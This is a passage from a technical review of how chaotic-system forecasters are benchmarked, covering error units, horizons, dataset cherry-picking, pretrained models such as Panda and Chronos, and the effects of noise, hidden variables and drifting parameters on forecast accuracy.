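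The 100-step washout may also affect scores. In Jaeger's 2001 network, the slowest-fading trace of the starting state shrank by about 5% per step. About 0.6% of it would remain after 100 steps, which is large compared with the network's NRMSE of 0.00028, but a negligible amount would remain after 1,000. The starting state may have faded faster in Roeschies and Igel's networks, in which case 100 steps were enough.

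### Auditing a claim

If an abstract includes the claim "RMSE 0.0004 on Mackey-Glass, best to date" but the paper gives few details, how much could the RMSE depend on each missing detail?

The first thing to check in a published score is its units. At τ = 17 the Mackey-Glass series has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a reported RMSE of 0.0004 is an NRMSE of 0.0017 if it is in the original units. If it was computed on a standardised series, or is a normalised error labelled "RMSE", the NRMSE is 0.0004. If it is a normalised squared error without the square root taken, the NRMSE is 0.02. These interpretations differ by up to a factor of 50.

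Rescaling can have a larger effect on Lorenz scores. Jaeger and Haas multiplied x by 0.01 before training and converted back before computing errors. Their basic method's NRMSE of 0.0047 is an RMSE of 0.037 in Lorenz's units but only 0.00037 in the network's, so the same forecasts would appear 100 times as accurate in a paper that reported RMSE without converting back.

The next thing to check is the forecast horizon. If 0.0004 is a one-step error at one value per time unit, the same forecaster could do much worse at step 84. If every step adds a new error of this size and all errors then grow at the rate λ, the total at step 84 is about 12 times the one-step error when the new errors are independent, and about 110 times when they all point in the same direction. These factors are rough because some of the error will die out instead of growing, but a one-step score still cannot be compared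 with Jaeger's.

The length of time covered by a horizon stated in steps depends on the sampling interval. At 0.1 time units per step, 84 steps cover 8.4 time units, over which a small error at τ = 17 grows by about 4 to 6%. Jaeger and Haas used 6 time units per step for τ = 30 and called that interval common. At that interval, 84 steps cover 504 time units, over which a small error at τ = 17 would grow 13- to 34-fold.

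Whether simple rules beat the claimed score also depends on the interval. For a sine wave with the same standard deviation and a period of 50, persistence has a one-step RMSE of about 0.03 at an interval of 1 and 0.003 at an interval of 0.1. At the shorter interval, extending a straight line through the last two values reduces the RMSE to about 0.00004. The real series bends more sharply than a sine wave, but the straight line's error could be several times larger and still be lower than the network's.

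If the paper omits the delay, τ, the effect on the score could be very large. Jaeger's scores differed by a factor of about 400 between τ = 17 and τ = 30. The amount of training data matters much less. Increasing it from 3,000 to 21,000 steps cut his error 2.3-fold at τ = 17 and 3.4-fold at τ = 30.

The precision of a score depends on the number of starting points. If the errors are normally distributed, an NRMSE has a standard error of about 22% with 10 starting points and 7% with 100. Scores can vary more than this from one random network to another. For the refined Mackey-Glass method, the standard deviation of log₁₀ NRMSE over ten repetitions was 0.25, a factor of 1.8 in either direction. For single Lorenz networks it was 0.54, a factor of 3.5. If the logarithms are normally distributed, reporting the best of ten networks instead of the average would lower the error by a factor of about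 2.4 for the Mackey-Glass method and 7 for the Lorenz networks.

Finally, a claim of "best to date" must be based on a comparison with other results on the same task. If 0.0004 is an RMSE in the original units for a direct forecast 6 time units ahead, it is about a quarter of ANFIS's error in 1993. If it is the error at step 84 of a free-running forecast at τ = 17, it is about 200 times the error of the refined method of 2004, or 50 times if 0.0004 is already normalised.

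Even when two methods are scored on the same task, researchers may have tuned only their own. The effect varies, but the 1980s scores for networks and polynomials were two to four times better than the ones Jang copied for the same kinds of method. An apparent lead of that size can disappear when someone competent tunes the rival method. The simplest remedy is to rerun the strongest rival on the new data, with as many tuning attempts as the new method had.

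### What a report must state

Wringe and colleagues ask authors for enough detail to repeat the whole experiment, including the size, connections and noise of a reservoir. To make a score on either system interpretable, a paper needs at least:

- the settings that produced the series, above all τ and the sampling interval in time units;
- the variables and past values the forecaster receives;
- the lengths of the washout, training, validation and test stretches;
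- the horizon in time units, and whether the forecast is one-step, direct or free-running;
- the formula for the error, and whether it applies to original or rescaled values;
- the number of runs, what changes between them, and the spread of the scores;
- the scores of persistence and a linear method on the same data;
- which rival scores the authors copied, and how they tuned the methods they reran.

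Wringe and colleagues also recommend finding the training length beyond which more data brings little improvement. This length varies between reservoirs and tasks, so 3,000 steps may be enough for one network but too few for another. Reporting this length gives readers another way to compare the networks.

Using a shared data file, like the one MathWorks distributes for Jang's task, makes comparisons exact and removes any doubt about constants and solvers. But everyone who uses that file tests on the same 500 examples, about ten humps of the series. If authors keep the designs that do well on those examples and drop the rest, published methods gradually become fitted to those ten humps, even if nobody trains on the test data. Wringe and colleagues note that runs with different inputs or internal weights are more likely to show how well a method emulates the dynamics in general, rather than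 how well it follows one particular sequence.

Because an equation can generate new data, researchers can report two scores, one on the shared file for comparison with earlier work and one on many new series generated with the same constants. If a method does clearly better on the shared file than on typical new series of the same length, while an untuned baseline does not, the method has probably been fitted to the file.

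## Comparisons across many chaotic systems

A method can do well on one equation because that equation happens to suit it. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Yao and Jiang, 2026) compared ten forecasters on four chaotic systems, training nine of them separately on each system. The systems were Lorenz, the Rössler system and the Chua circuit, which have three variables each, and Lorenz-96, a toy model of the weather, also devised by Lorenz, with eight variables arranged in a ring. Each training series had 30,000 points, or about 1,000 Lyapunov times. The table gives the valid prediction times, in Lyapunov times, for five of the established methods. TimesNet is a convolutional network, Crossformer is a transformer, and LSTNet combines convolution and recurrence.

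| Method | Lorenz | Rössler | Chua | Lorenz-96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 3.40 | 7.00 | 2.43 | 0.17 |
| Crossformer | 1.83 | 7.80 | 6.97 | 0.45 |
| LSTNet | 1.97 | 4.51 | 8.29 | 0.98 |
| N-BEATS | 1.20 | 7.20 | 3.73 | 0.34 |
| NVAR | 1.17 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 1.53 |

A different one of the five models does best on each system. Someone who tested only on Lorenz would choose TimesNet, which comes last on Lorenz-96. Yao and Jiang's method, PAC-LLM, beats all five on every system, with 4.57 Lyapunov times on Lorenz and 1.77 on Lorenz-96.

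Some of the disagreement probably comes from poor baselines. The NVAR of Gauthier and colleagues tracked the Lorenz system for about five Lyapunov times after training on 400 points, but the NVAR in this comparison tracked it for only 1.17 after training on 30,000. The only nonlinear term in the Rössler equations is a product of two variables, which NVAR's quadratic terms include, so a well-configured NVAR should track that system for much longer than the 0.13 Lyapunov times reported here.

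### How much the choice of data can hide

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) examined how far an author can improve a method's ranking just by choosing the data. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, they ran 13 methods on 13 standard datasets, none of them chaotic, from areas such as sales, tourism, road traffic and electricity. They ranked the methods by sMAPE, then searched for the datasets that made each method look best.

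Papers typically use four datasets. Depending on which four are chosen, 6 of the 13 methods (46%) could come first and 10 (77%) could reach the top three. With three datasets, 7 could come first. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but 10 methods could still reach the top three. Informer, a transformer whose rank varied widely between datasets, could come first on selections of up to five datasets.

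These figures describe what an author could achieve by deliberate cherry-picking, so they overstate the bias in an honest paper. But Roque and colleagues also count accidental selection as cherry-picking, and chance alone can often produce a favorable result. Suppose 13 methods are equally good and the winner on each system is random. A given method then has an 8% chance of winning on any one system. If its developers try 13 systems and publish the best result, they have a 65% chance of having at least one win to publish.

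### What Gilpin collected

Gilpin's 2021 collection makes this kind of selection easier to avoid. It began with 131 systems from fields including astrophysics, neuroscience and ecology, and users' suggestions had brought it to 135 by 2023. A chaotic system qualified only if it had been named in published work and Gilpin could reproduce its chaos himself. He left out systems whose chaos eventually dies away, and excluded discrete maps from the study. He kept one non-chaotic system, a torus, whose motion combines two frequencies and never exactly repeats.

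Gilpin acknowledges that published systems may be unusual, since researchers publish what they find striking. Those who name a chaotic system also tend to prefer short equations, and most of the equations in the collection have mainly quadratic nonlinearities. The attractors are also low-dimensional, with an average Kaplan-Yorke dimension of 2.19, close to the Lorenz attractor's 2.06. Gilpin points out that chaos is rare in models with few variables, like those in the collection, but becomes common as the number of coupled variables grows.

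The 135 systems are not 135 independent tests, because some are closely related. Nineteen belong to one family, named after Julien Sprott, who looked for algebraically simple chaotic flows. The collection also has several variants of the Lorenz system, including bounded, coupled and hyperchaotic versions. The Chen system, another system in the collection, has the same two nonlinear terms as Lorenz, xz and xy, but different linear terms. When Gilpin compared the systems by 747 statistical features of their trajectories, the Sprott systems and other scroll-shaped attractors formed clusters. A simple average therefore counts a method's success on one such shape many times. Averaging within each family first would reduce the problem.

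### The studies of 2021 and 2023

In 2021, Gilpin tested 16 methods by forecasting one variable at a time over two dominant periods. N-BEATS and a transformer had the lowest median errors and were among the best three methods on nearly every system. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, also did well and took much less computation to train. The methods ranked in the same order under all eight error measures.

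The 2023 study was larger, with 24 methods, 17 measures and all of each system's variables. For each system, Gilpin generated two trajectories from different starting states. He trained each method on ten periods (1,000 points) of the first trajectory and had it forecast the next two. He used these forecasts to choose how many past values the method received, or the nearest equivalent setting. He then retrained the method on ten periods of the second trajectory and had it forecast up to 50 more.

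N-BEATS, its variant N-HiTS, the transformer and the LSTM did best. Gilpin suggests that N-BEATS and N-HiTS benefit from building a forecast out of parts with different time scales, because many chaotic systems keep returning to certain loops, such as those on either side of the Lorenz attractor.

A temporal convolutional network, which had been competitive in 2021, did unexpectedly badly in 2023. Its forecasts became unstable at long horizons and left the attractor. Nearly all the systems were the same in both years, so the longer forecasts and the extra variables must explain most of the decline in performance.

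Echo state networks and NVAR were competitive with about a hundredth of the training time. NVAR and neural ordinary differential equations, in which a network learns the rates of change and a solver integrates them, improved quickly with little data. With more data, they levelled off at higher errors than the best large networks. But N-BEATS also did well with little data, so saving computing time is a stronger reason to use reservoir methods than needing less data.

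Gilpin tuned only one setting per method and left the others at their defaults. Every echo state network had 500 units, for example, although reservoirs can be very sensitive to such choices. Partly for this reason, he declines to endorse particular methods. The ranking is most useful to someone who plans to run these methods with little tuning.

The models also ranked differently on long-term statistics. NVAR reproduced the power spectrum best, while N-BEATS and N-HiTS were clearly ahead on fractal dimension. The LSTM beat N-BEATS on the Lyapunov spectrum. Neural ordinary differential equations did surprisingly well on the largest Lyapunov exponent, despite fairly weak point forecasts.

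Exponential smoothing was one of the weaker methods in Gilpin's study, but in the study by Roque and colleagues, a version of it tied with N-HiTS for the best median rank and was the steadier of the two. Both studies are broad, yet their results for exponential smoothing are nearly opposite. Many of the series that Roque and colleagues used have trends and seasonal patterns, and adding more chaotic systems to Gilpin's collection would not show how a method handles those.

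### What 14 Lyapunov times means

In the 2023 study, the best models' forecasts lasted 14 ± 2 Lyapunov times on average. Gilpin compares this with about 10 in recent work on single systems and about 5 before large machine-learning models became common. One N-BEATS forecast of Mackey-Glass tracked the oscillation for about 22 Lyapunov times.

The number of cycles in 22 Lyapunov times depends on the equation's constants. The collection probably uses the constants for the chaotic case in Glass and Mackey's figures, which correspond to a delay of about 20 in the usual time units. Yik and colleagues give a Lyapunov time of 131 time units for that delay, and each cycle lasts roughly 55, so 22 Lyapunov times is about 50 cycles. The test was also 50 cycles long, so the forecast may have reached the end without failing, in which case 22 is only a lower limit. With a delay of 17, 22 Lyapunov times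 would be 63 to 87 cycles, more than the test contained.

The average of 14 depends on what counts as failure. Gilpin gives two definitions:

- The latest time at which sMAPE is below 50 gives 13.9 ± 2.8 Lyapunov times.
- The first doubling of the accumulated point errors gives 15 ± 5.3.

The means are close, but the second definition has almost twice the spread, so the two could disagree considerably on individual systems.

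The first definition is also generous, because Gilpin's sMAPE is an average over the whole forecast so far. Suppose a forecast is perfect until time T and then follows an unrelated path on the attractor, with an sMAPE of 144 from then on. The running average reaches 50 when

144·(t − T)/t = 50

which gives t = 1.53T. A reported time of 13.9 would then correspond to a forecast that failed after about 9. The definition works even less well for Mackey-Glass in its original units, where even a flat line scores only about 20 and would never count as a failure.

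Even 9 Lyapunov times would be remarkable after training on 1,000 points. Errors grow by a factor of about 8,000 over 9 Lyapunov times and 1.2 million over 14. Jaeger and Haas needed 20 networks of 1,000 units each to follow Mackey-Glass for about 10 Lyapunov times. In the comparison by Yao and Jiang, N-BEATS had 30 times as much training data as in Gilpin's study but lasted only 1.2 Lyapunov times on Lorenz and 7.2 on Rössler, its best result. Yao and Jiang used a stricter error threshold (an sMAPE of 30), coarser sampling and a fixed input length. These differences could explain some of the gap but seem unlikely to explain all of it. It would be unwise to count on N-BEATS to forecast a new system accurately for 14 Lyapunov times.

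### Does a larger Lyapunov exponent mean a worse forecast?

The two studies seem to disagree about how strongly forecast error correlates with λ. In 2021, Gilpin found that the best model's error correlated strongly with λ across systems, and more weakly with fractal dimension and entropy. In the 2023 study, the large models' errors correlated only weakly with λ, and the correlation disappeared at long horizons.

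Gilpin offers two explanations for the later result. One is that large models are not yet good enough for λ to limit them, so their forecasts fail for other reasons. The other is that λ is not the only property that makes a system hard to predict over long times.

The first explanation doesn't account for the change between the studies. If λ matters only once models are good enough, the correlation should have strengthened as the models improved, but it weakened. The second explanation is plausible because two systems with the same λ can differ greatly in how hard their rules are to learn, for example if one moves smoothly and the other in sudden spikes. However, the obvious alternatives to λ did worse than λ in 2021, at least over short horizons.

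Much of the conflict may come from how the studies measured time. In 2021 every forecast covered two periods, while in 2023 Gilpin reported errors by the number of Lyapunov times elapsed. Suppose one system has 0.5 Lyapunov times per period and another has 1.5. After two periods, a small error grows by a factor of 2.7 in the first system and 20 in the second, so error rises with λ. After two Lyapunov times, it grows by a factor of 7.4 in both. Measuring time in Lyapunov times therefore removes most of λ's effect on error before anyone calculates a correlation.

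The correlation would disappear at long horizons anyway. Once every forecast has diverged from the true trajectory, the error depends on the shape of the attractor and the scoring formula, not on how quickly the forecast diverged.

The 2023 forecasts could show whether the choice of time unit is responsible. If it is, the errors after two periods should still correlate strongly with λ per period, but the errors after two Lyapunov times should not. λ has to be expressed per period because its value depends on the unit of time.

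Gilpin also found that, for nearly all methods, the errors at one Lyapunov time best predicted how the systems ranked in difficulty over the whole forecast. That makes one Lyapunov time a sensible horizon for comparing systems, although forecasting accurately over such a short time is not impressive.

### Pretrained models on unfamiliar systems

Every method in Gilpin's two studies was trained on the system it had to forecast, unlike pretrained models. Zhang and Gilpin tested one pretrained model, Chronos, which had been trained on general time series. According to Yao and Jiang's summary of that work, Chronos picked up nonlinear patterns from the context and preserved the statistics of the attractors. Later work proposed context parroting as a simpler explanation for much of its success.

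Newer models train on chaos itself. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *PANDA*, began with 129 systems from Gilpin's collection and bred about 20,000 new ones from them. They picked two systems at random, changed their constants slightly, and let the first drive the second:

dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = a·g(y) + b·f(x)

Here f and g are the rules of the two parents, x and y are their respective sets of variables, and a and b are scaling factors. They then discarded any offspring that came to rest, diverged or repeated regularly. Their model, Panda, is a transformer that processes the series in patches of 16 points and combines information across variables.

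The test set contained about 9,300 systems descended from 20 of the 129 founders, chosen at random. The training data included no descendants of those 20. Each model received 512 points as input, roughly five periods. The table gives the median sMAPE over 128 and 512 steps and the mean Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution of states. The last column covers only the final 2,048 of 3,584 forecast steps. Lower values are better in every column.

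| Model | sMAPE, 128 steps | sMAPE, 512 steps | Divergence, all 3,584 steps | Divergence, last 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 27.6 | 46.3 | 4.44 | 15.25 |
| Chronos, retrained on the chaotic systems | 30.3 | 48.8 | 3.34 | 7.00 |
| Chronos, larger, not retrained | 36.0 | 53.5 | 3.73 | 7.37 |
| DynaMix | 47.1 | 60.8 | 3.37 | 3.50 |

Panda has the lowest point errors and DynaMix the highest. Late in a long forecast, the order reverses because Panda's forecasts drift to the mean while DynaMix's keep moving around an attractor. Over moderate lengths, the ranking depends on the method used to estimate the divergence. At 512 steps, Panda ranks first under a method that places a small Gaussian around each point, but the retrained Chronos ranks first under the method that DynaMix's developers use. Lai and colleagues caution that the comparison is unfair to DynaMix, which benefits from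 a context longer than 512 points.

Most of Panda's lead over Chronos in sMAPE comes from its training data. A Chronos model with 46 million parameters had a median sMAPE of 38.2 over 128 steps, and retraining it on the chaotic systems cut this to 27.0. A Panda model of similar size scored 26.2. The new data therefore account for about 11 points of the 12-point gap, and the new design for less than one. The design helps more on mean absolute error, where Panda scored 0.34 and the retrained Chronos 0.49.

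For the smaller models in the table, the difference in sMAPE between Panda and the retrained Chronos is only just statistically significant at 512 steps (p = 0.03). It is not significant if Chronos draws ten random forecasts instead of one (p = 0.33).

Another experiment supports training on many systems. Lai and colleagues varied the number of systems in the training data from about 156 to 20,000 while keeping the total number of training points fixed. Errors on unseen systems fell as the number of systems rose, so adding data from a new system helped more than adding trajectories from one already included.

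### How new the test systems are

The 9,300 systems in the Panda test are less varied than their number suggests, because they all descend from 20 founders. Lai and colleagues found that an evolved system diverged from its driven parent by 5.4 on average, compared with 8.5 from its driving parent and 9.0 from unrelated founders. An evolved system is thus largely a disturbed version of its driven parent. If both parents of every test system were among the 20 held-out founders, the test consists mostly of variations on 20 attractors. If some test systems also had a parent from the training group, they could be even closer to the training data.

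The split between training and test systems also follows names and ancestry, but systems with different names can have similar equations. For example, the Chen system could be in the test set while the similar Lorenz system is in the training set. Holding out whole families of systems would give a stricter test.

Two spatially extended systems provide better evidence that Panda can forecast systems unlike those it trained on. One is the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, which describes a flame front, and the other is a simulation of the vortices behind a cylinder in a flow. Panda trained only on small sets of ordinary differential equations, three variables at a time, but it still had lower errors than the other pretrained models. It also beat two networks designed for spatially extended systems, but this is weak evidence because those networks saw only one past step when forecasting.

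Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained *ChaosNexus* on Panda's 20,000 systems and tested it on the same 9,300 or so. The model processes each series at several time scales and also receives a summary of its frequencies. They report better long-term statistics than earlier pretrained models, with competitive point errors. Part of the gain may come from the training objective, which penalises any mismatch between the predicted and true distributions of states, whereas Panda was trained on squared error alone. As more developers compare their models on descendants of the same 20 founders, they become more likely to favour designs that happen to suit those founders.

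PAC-LLM, which won the comparison by Yao and Jiang, contains two layers of the language model GPT-2, but the rest of it is trained separately on each system, so it is not a pretrained forecaster in this sense. The language model contributes little. Replacing it with an untrained transformer that works directly on the numbers reduced the valid prediction time from 4.57 to 4.12 Lyapunov times on Lorenz, and from 9.53 to 9.52 on Rössler.

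That comparison also tested Panda, a tenth forecaster, whose valid prediction time was 0.02 Lyapunov times on Lorenz and zero on the other three systems. Every model received only 30 points of context, which is less than two of Panda's patches, whereas Panda had trained with 512 points. The other nine models had trained on 30,000 points from the system they were forecasting. The result is a good reason not to use Panda on very short records, but it doesn't show that PAC-LLM forecasts chaos better than Panda when a normal amount of context is available.

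### Lorenz in the training data

Lorenz is one of Panda's 129 founding systems. Because 20 of these were held out at random, Lorenz and the systems derived from it had an 84% chance of being in the training group. Lai and colleagues report that DynaMix was also trained on systems from the founding pool. A good Lorenz forecast from such a model may therefore reflect memorized training data. Excluding Lorenz alone would hardly help, because at least one close relative would almost certainly remain in the training data.

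The usual ways of disguising the system are also weak, because Panda's training data already include altered constants, delayed copies of variables, and linear mixtures of variables. A tester could instead apply a nonlinear but reversible change, such as replacing x with exp(x/10), which distorts the attractor's shape but leaves its dimension and the Lyapunov exponent unchanged. This could also make the rule harder to learn, so the tester should run a method trained from scratch on both versions as well. If only the pretrained model gets much worse, it was probably relying on familiarity with the original system.

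Mackey-Glass may now be the better test for models trained only on ordinary differential equations, because it is a delay equation and so differs in form from Panda's founding systems.

Lorenz remains a fair test for a method trained from scratch on the Lorenz series alone. It cannot show whether a model trained on Gilpin's collection can forecast a system absent from its training data, because the collection includes Lorenz. Prior training on the system is not always unfair, since a model trained on similar equations would be useful for forecasting a real convection loop.

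## What noise, hidden variables and changing conditions do to forecasts

A real convection loop would be harder to forecast than the Lorenz equations, even for someone who knew those equations exactly. Thermometer readings contain errors, vibrations disturb the fluid, some variables go unmeasured, and the heating may change. The standard Lorenz and Mackey-Glass series have none of these problems, but a researcher can add them to a simulation one at a time and measure how much each one increases forecast error.

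### Two kinds of noise

Observation noise affects the measurements but not the system, so one can simulate it by adding a random number to each stored value after the integration. Process noise affects the system itself. Simulating it requires adding random numbers to the state during the integration, so that they also influence later states.

Observation noise shortens a forecast because the forecaster starts from a slightly wrong state. Suppose the measurement error is 1% of the standard deviation, the forecaster has the true equations, and it takes the latest measurement at face value. With a threshold of 0.4 standard deviations, its valid prediction time is about

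ln(0.4/0.01) = 3.7 Lyapunov times

Even tiny measurement errors would greatly shorten the longest published forecasts. *Reservoir computing with large valid prediction time for the Lorenz system* reports more than 30 Lyapunov times on noise-free data, where overfitting can be an advantage. If the measurements were wrong by one millionth of the standard deviation, the same formula would give 13 Lyapunov times.

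Filtering raises this cap. Older measurements also contain information about the present state, because the equations connect the two, so a forecaster can combine them into a better starting estimate. The benefit levels off because the error in an old measurement has been growing ever since. If the measurement errors are independent and have size s, the best possible estimate has an error in the growing direction of about

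δ = s·√(1 − exp(−2λh))

where h is the sampling interval. For Lorenz values 0.05 time units apart, filtering cuts an error of 1% to 0.29% and raises the cap from 3.7 to 4.9 Lyapunov times. For values 0.01 apart, the cap is 5.7. Better instruments would raise it further.

With process noise, a forecaster can have the true equations and the exact starting state and still fail. The disturbances that will push the system off its predicted path have not happened yet, so no model can infer them from past data. If each disturbance has size s, arrives at intervals of h and then grows at the rate λ, the squared error after T Lyapunov times is about

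s²·(exp(2T) − 1)/(exp(2λh) − 1)

The table gives the resulting limits for a perfect model of the Lorenz system, in Lyapunov times, again with a threshold of 0.4.

| Noise, relative to the standard deviation | Observation noise, no filtering | Process noise every 0.05 time units | Process noise every 0.01 time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

These are rough figures, since some of each disturbance dies out instead of growing.

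Durstewitz and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three Lorenz series that had the same constants and starting state. With 1% noise the series soon separated, and with 10% noise the researchers considered prediction beyond one Lyapunov time "hopeless". They advise great care with any claim to forecast a noisy chaotic system for longer than that. The table supports this view at 10% noise, but at 1% a perfect model could forecast about two Lyapunov times ahead. Whether such a claim can be right therefore depends on how strong the noise is and how often it acts.

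A percentage alone doesn't specify the strength of process noise. If a program adds a disturbance of fixed size at every integration step, halving the step makes the noise stronger. The usual fix is to multiply each disturbance by the square root of the step. The accumulated noise then grows with the square root of time, so its effect on a cycle depends on how many time units the cycle lasts. A Mackey-Glass cycle at τ = 17 lasts about 50 time units and a Lorenz cycle about 0.75, so the same setting disturbs a Mackey-Glass cycle about eight times as much. Authors should state how much noise accumulates over one cycle or one Lyapunov time.

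### Forecasters on noisy series

Sangiorgio and colleagues added observation noise to four chaotic maps, including the logistic map. One of their forecasters was the true equation, started from the noisy values. The table shows how many Lyapunov times passed before R² fell below 0.5 (an NRMSE of 0.71).

| Observation noise | True equations | LSTM trained on its own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | at least 6.8 |
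| 0.5% | 3.9–4.5 | 4.3–4.6 |
| 1% | 3.3–3.5 | 3.9–4.0 |
| 5% | 2.1–2.3 | 2.1–2.6 |

When the true equations were used to forecast, cutting the noise tenfold extended the forecast horizon by 1.7 to 2.3 Lyapunov times, roughly the expected ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The horizons were shorter than the simple formula predicts at this threshold, which is 4.3 Lyapunov times at 1% noise. This is probably because R² pools the squared errors from all starting points, so the fastest-growing errors dominate.

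The LSTM did better than the true equations even on the logistic map, where it received only the latest value and so could not average past values to estimate the state better. There it probably gained by moving its forecasts towards the mean as the uncertainty grew, which lowers the squared error. Networks trained to predict one step ahead stayed accurate for about as long as the true equations. At 5% noise nearly all the methods were equally accurate, so a test at that level would hardly distinguish a good model from a perfect one.

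Gilpin found a similar convergence when he repeated his 2021 comparison with noise. The methods' scores differed most at low noise and grew closer as the noise increased. He first set the noise amplitude to 20% of each variable's standard deviation, then varied it until it exceeded the signal. He seems to have used process noise, as he did for the noisy series stored in his collection, where the noise amplitude is one fortieth of the standard deviation.

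Gilpin describes the ranking as stable in his main text, even when noise dominates the signal, but as "somewhat stable" in the supplement, and the order of the methods does change. The deep networks still did well. The random forest got noticeably worse, while regression on sine waves overtook several methods that are more sophisticated. Gilpin reused the settings tuned for the original experiments, so some methods might have recovered with retuning. These results make the best methods on clean data a reasonable first choice for noisy data, but their lead will probably be smaller.

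Some methods may also deteriorate more quickly than others. Durstewitz and colleagues found that, on a Lorenz system with process noise, 64-step errors rose more slowly for models trained to reconstruct the dynamics than for ordinary forecasting models. They develop reconstruction models themselves, so a replication by another group would be useful.

A noisy benchmark must also specify whether the clean or the noisy values count as the truth. *Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems* (2021) fed one noisy Lorenz variable into a reservoir and trained a network on the reservoir's states to output the clean variable one step ahead. The network learned to filter and forecast together, but it needed clean training targets, which exist only in a simulation. Training on the noisy values and using the clean ones only for scoring is closer to practice. If forecasts are scored against noisy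 values, the noise adds to the measured error, so with 20% observation noise even a perfect forecast has an NRMSE of about 0.2.

These scores are hard to judge without a reference score, which the true equations can supply. The equations start from the noisy measurements if the data has observation noise, and from the exact state if it has process noise. A forecaster can beat the reference score by filtering the measurements or by moving its forecasts towards the mean as they become uncertain. A paper should report both scores, the kind and strength of the noise, and whether the training data contained it.

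### Hidden variables

On noise-free data, hiding y and z need not reduce forecast accuracy much, because delay embedding can use past values of x in their place. Jaeger and Haas's networks received only x as input, and their forecasts took about 11 Lyapunov times to reach their greatest error.

Other methods lose more when variables are hidden. *Next-Generation Reservoir Computing for Dynamical Inference* (2025) trained an NVAR on x alone. Its forecast diverged after roughly one Lyapunov time, although it reproduced the shape of the attractor well. The NVAR of Gauthier and colleagues, which was trained on all three variables, lasted about five Lyapunov times. The studies may differ in other ways, but hiding y and z would plausibly shorten the forecast. When x, y and z are all observed, NVAR includes every product in the Lorenz equations. Recovering z from x requires dividing by x, which no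 finite polynomial can match exactly.

Durstewitz and colleagues varied the number of visible variables in a 20-variable version of Lorenz-96, a toy weather model. The number made little difference to how well a recurrent network reproduced the distribution of states. This is good evidence that a network can reproduce long-term statistics from partial observations, but it doesn't show that point forecasts are equally robust.

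Hidden variables reduce how far ahead a system can be forecast, and they do so much more when the measurements are noisy. An error of 0.001 in x is 0.013% of its standard deviation, and would allow a forecast of about 8 Lyapunov times if all three variables were visible with equally small errors. If the forecaster must estimate z from three values of x spaced 0.01 apart, the same error can make the estimate wrong by 0.5, or 6% of z's standard deviation. This lowers the limit to about 1.9 Lyapunov times. Spacing the values 0.05 apart raises it to about 5, and a longer window would raise it further.

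*Reservoir computing with logistic map* (2024) shows a similar sensitivity to noise in a task that involves no forecasting, inferring one variable of a chaotic system, y, from another, x. The reservoir computer's RMSE rose nearly fiftyfold, from 0.0015 without noise to 0.072 with noise of strength 0.01.

Some missing information can't be recovered from the observed variables. A forecaster can't tell from past values of z which spiral the Lorenz system is on, and can't use any variable to infer a part of the system that doesn't affect that variable.

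A benchmark can offer the same trajectory in several versions: all variables, x alone, and x alone with noise. The forecasting method should have to select its own window of past values, since someone with real measurements would not know the attractor's dimension. One common way to do this, false nearest neighbours, adds past values one at a time. If two states that looked close move far apart when another value is added, they only looked close because the window was too short. A paper using the benchmark should report the variables supplied, the window chosen and the score on each version, so that readers can see how much hiding variables reduces accuracy.

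### Drifting parameters

When a parameter drifts, the rule that a forecaster learned from the past goes out of date. Sangiorgio and colleagues let the constant r of the logistic map, which is 4 in the usual chaotic version, vary slowly between 2.9 and 3.7 over 10,000 steps. The series settled down, repeated regularly and became chaotic in turn. (They call this structural noise, although the drift is smooth and contains nothing random.)

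Given only the latest value, none of their methods could forecast even one step accurately. Given two values, the one-step forecasts were almost perfect. The map explains why, since

r ≈ x(t)/[x(t − 1)·(1 − x(t − 1))]

so two successive values reveal the current r. The drift is also periodic, so a long enough training series contains every value of r that the test will use. This experiment shows that a forecaster can recognise familiar conditions, but new ones are harder.

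Even a small change in one of a system's constants can make forecasts less accurate. If ρ in the Lorenz system rises from 28 to 30, the rate of change of y shifts by twice the value of x. When x is 8, a perfect model of the old system makes an error of about 0.8 in y after only 0.05 time units, or 9% of y's standard deviation, before chaos has amplified the error.

Researchers who test forecasters on Mackey-Glass with different delays often retrain the forecaster for each delay, as Yik and colleagues did in *NeuroBench*. *Quantumness and Learning Performance in Reservoir Computing with a Single Oscillator* (2023) also retrained for each delay, and found that longer delays remained learnable if the input was longer. Such results show that a method can learn each delay separately, but they don't show that a trained forecaster can still forecast well when the delay changes.

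A direct test of changing conditions would train a forecaster on the Mackey-Glass series with a delay of τ = 17, then forecast at τ = 18 without retraining. The forecaster would then base the production term on a value one time unit too recent. Near x = 1, this causes an error of about 0.012 per time unit, or 5% of the standard deviation. That is far larger than the one-step errors of good forecasters on the standard series.

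### Shifts to a new kind of behaviour

A drifting parameter can also carry a system across a tipping point, where its behaviour changes in kind. Patel and Ott (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics*, tested this on a Lorenz system with

ρ(t) = 154 + 8·exp(t/100)

In one test, the Lorenz parameter ρ changes over time. It starts far above its usual value of 28, in a range where the system oscillates regularly. At about t = 40, ρ passes 166 and the motion becomes chaotic. A reservoir computer was trained mainly on the regular motion and had to predict both the change to chaos and the behaviour after it. Its input included a signal that changed steadily with time, but not ρ itself.

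The forecast of the new behaviour failed when ρ drifted too slowly, but succeeded once the system had process noise. Patel and Ott attribute this to the noisy system visiting a wider range of states. A regular oscillation follows a nearly closed curve, and data from that curve alone don't determine how the system behaves elsewhere. Noise can therefore make the system's rule easier to learn, even though it shortens the time over which point forecasts stay accurate.

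Choosing the network's settings in the standard way did not work consistently, so Patel and Ott used two validation stretches, a short one just before the forecast to test point accuracy and a longer, earlier one to test long-term behaviour. Because regression tends to learn the noise-free rule, they also added randomly drawn training errors to each free-running step to restore the noise.

Neither a reservoir trained on data alone nor an inaccurate model of the system could predict one abrupt transition, but combining them worked. The transition was of a kind that does not reverse when the parameter returns to its old value. Partial knowledge of the equations also helps when the system's parameters stay constant. On the ordinary Lorenz system, Pathak and colleagues combined a deliberately imperfect model with a reservoir of 50 units, and its forecasts stayed accurate for about as long as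 those of a 500-unit reservoir alone.

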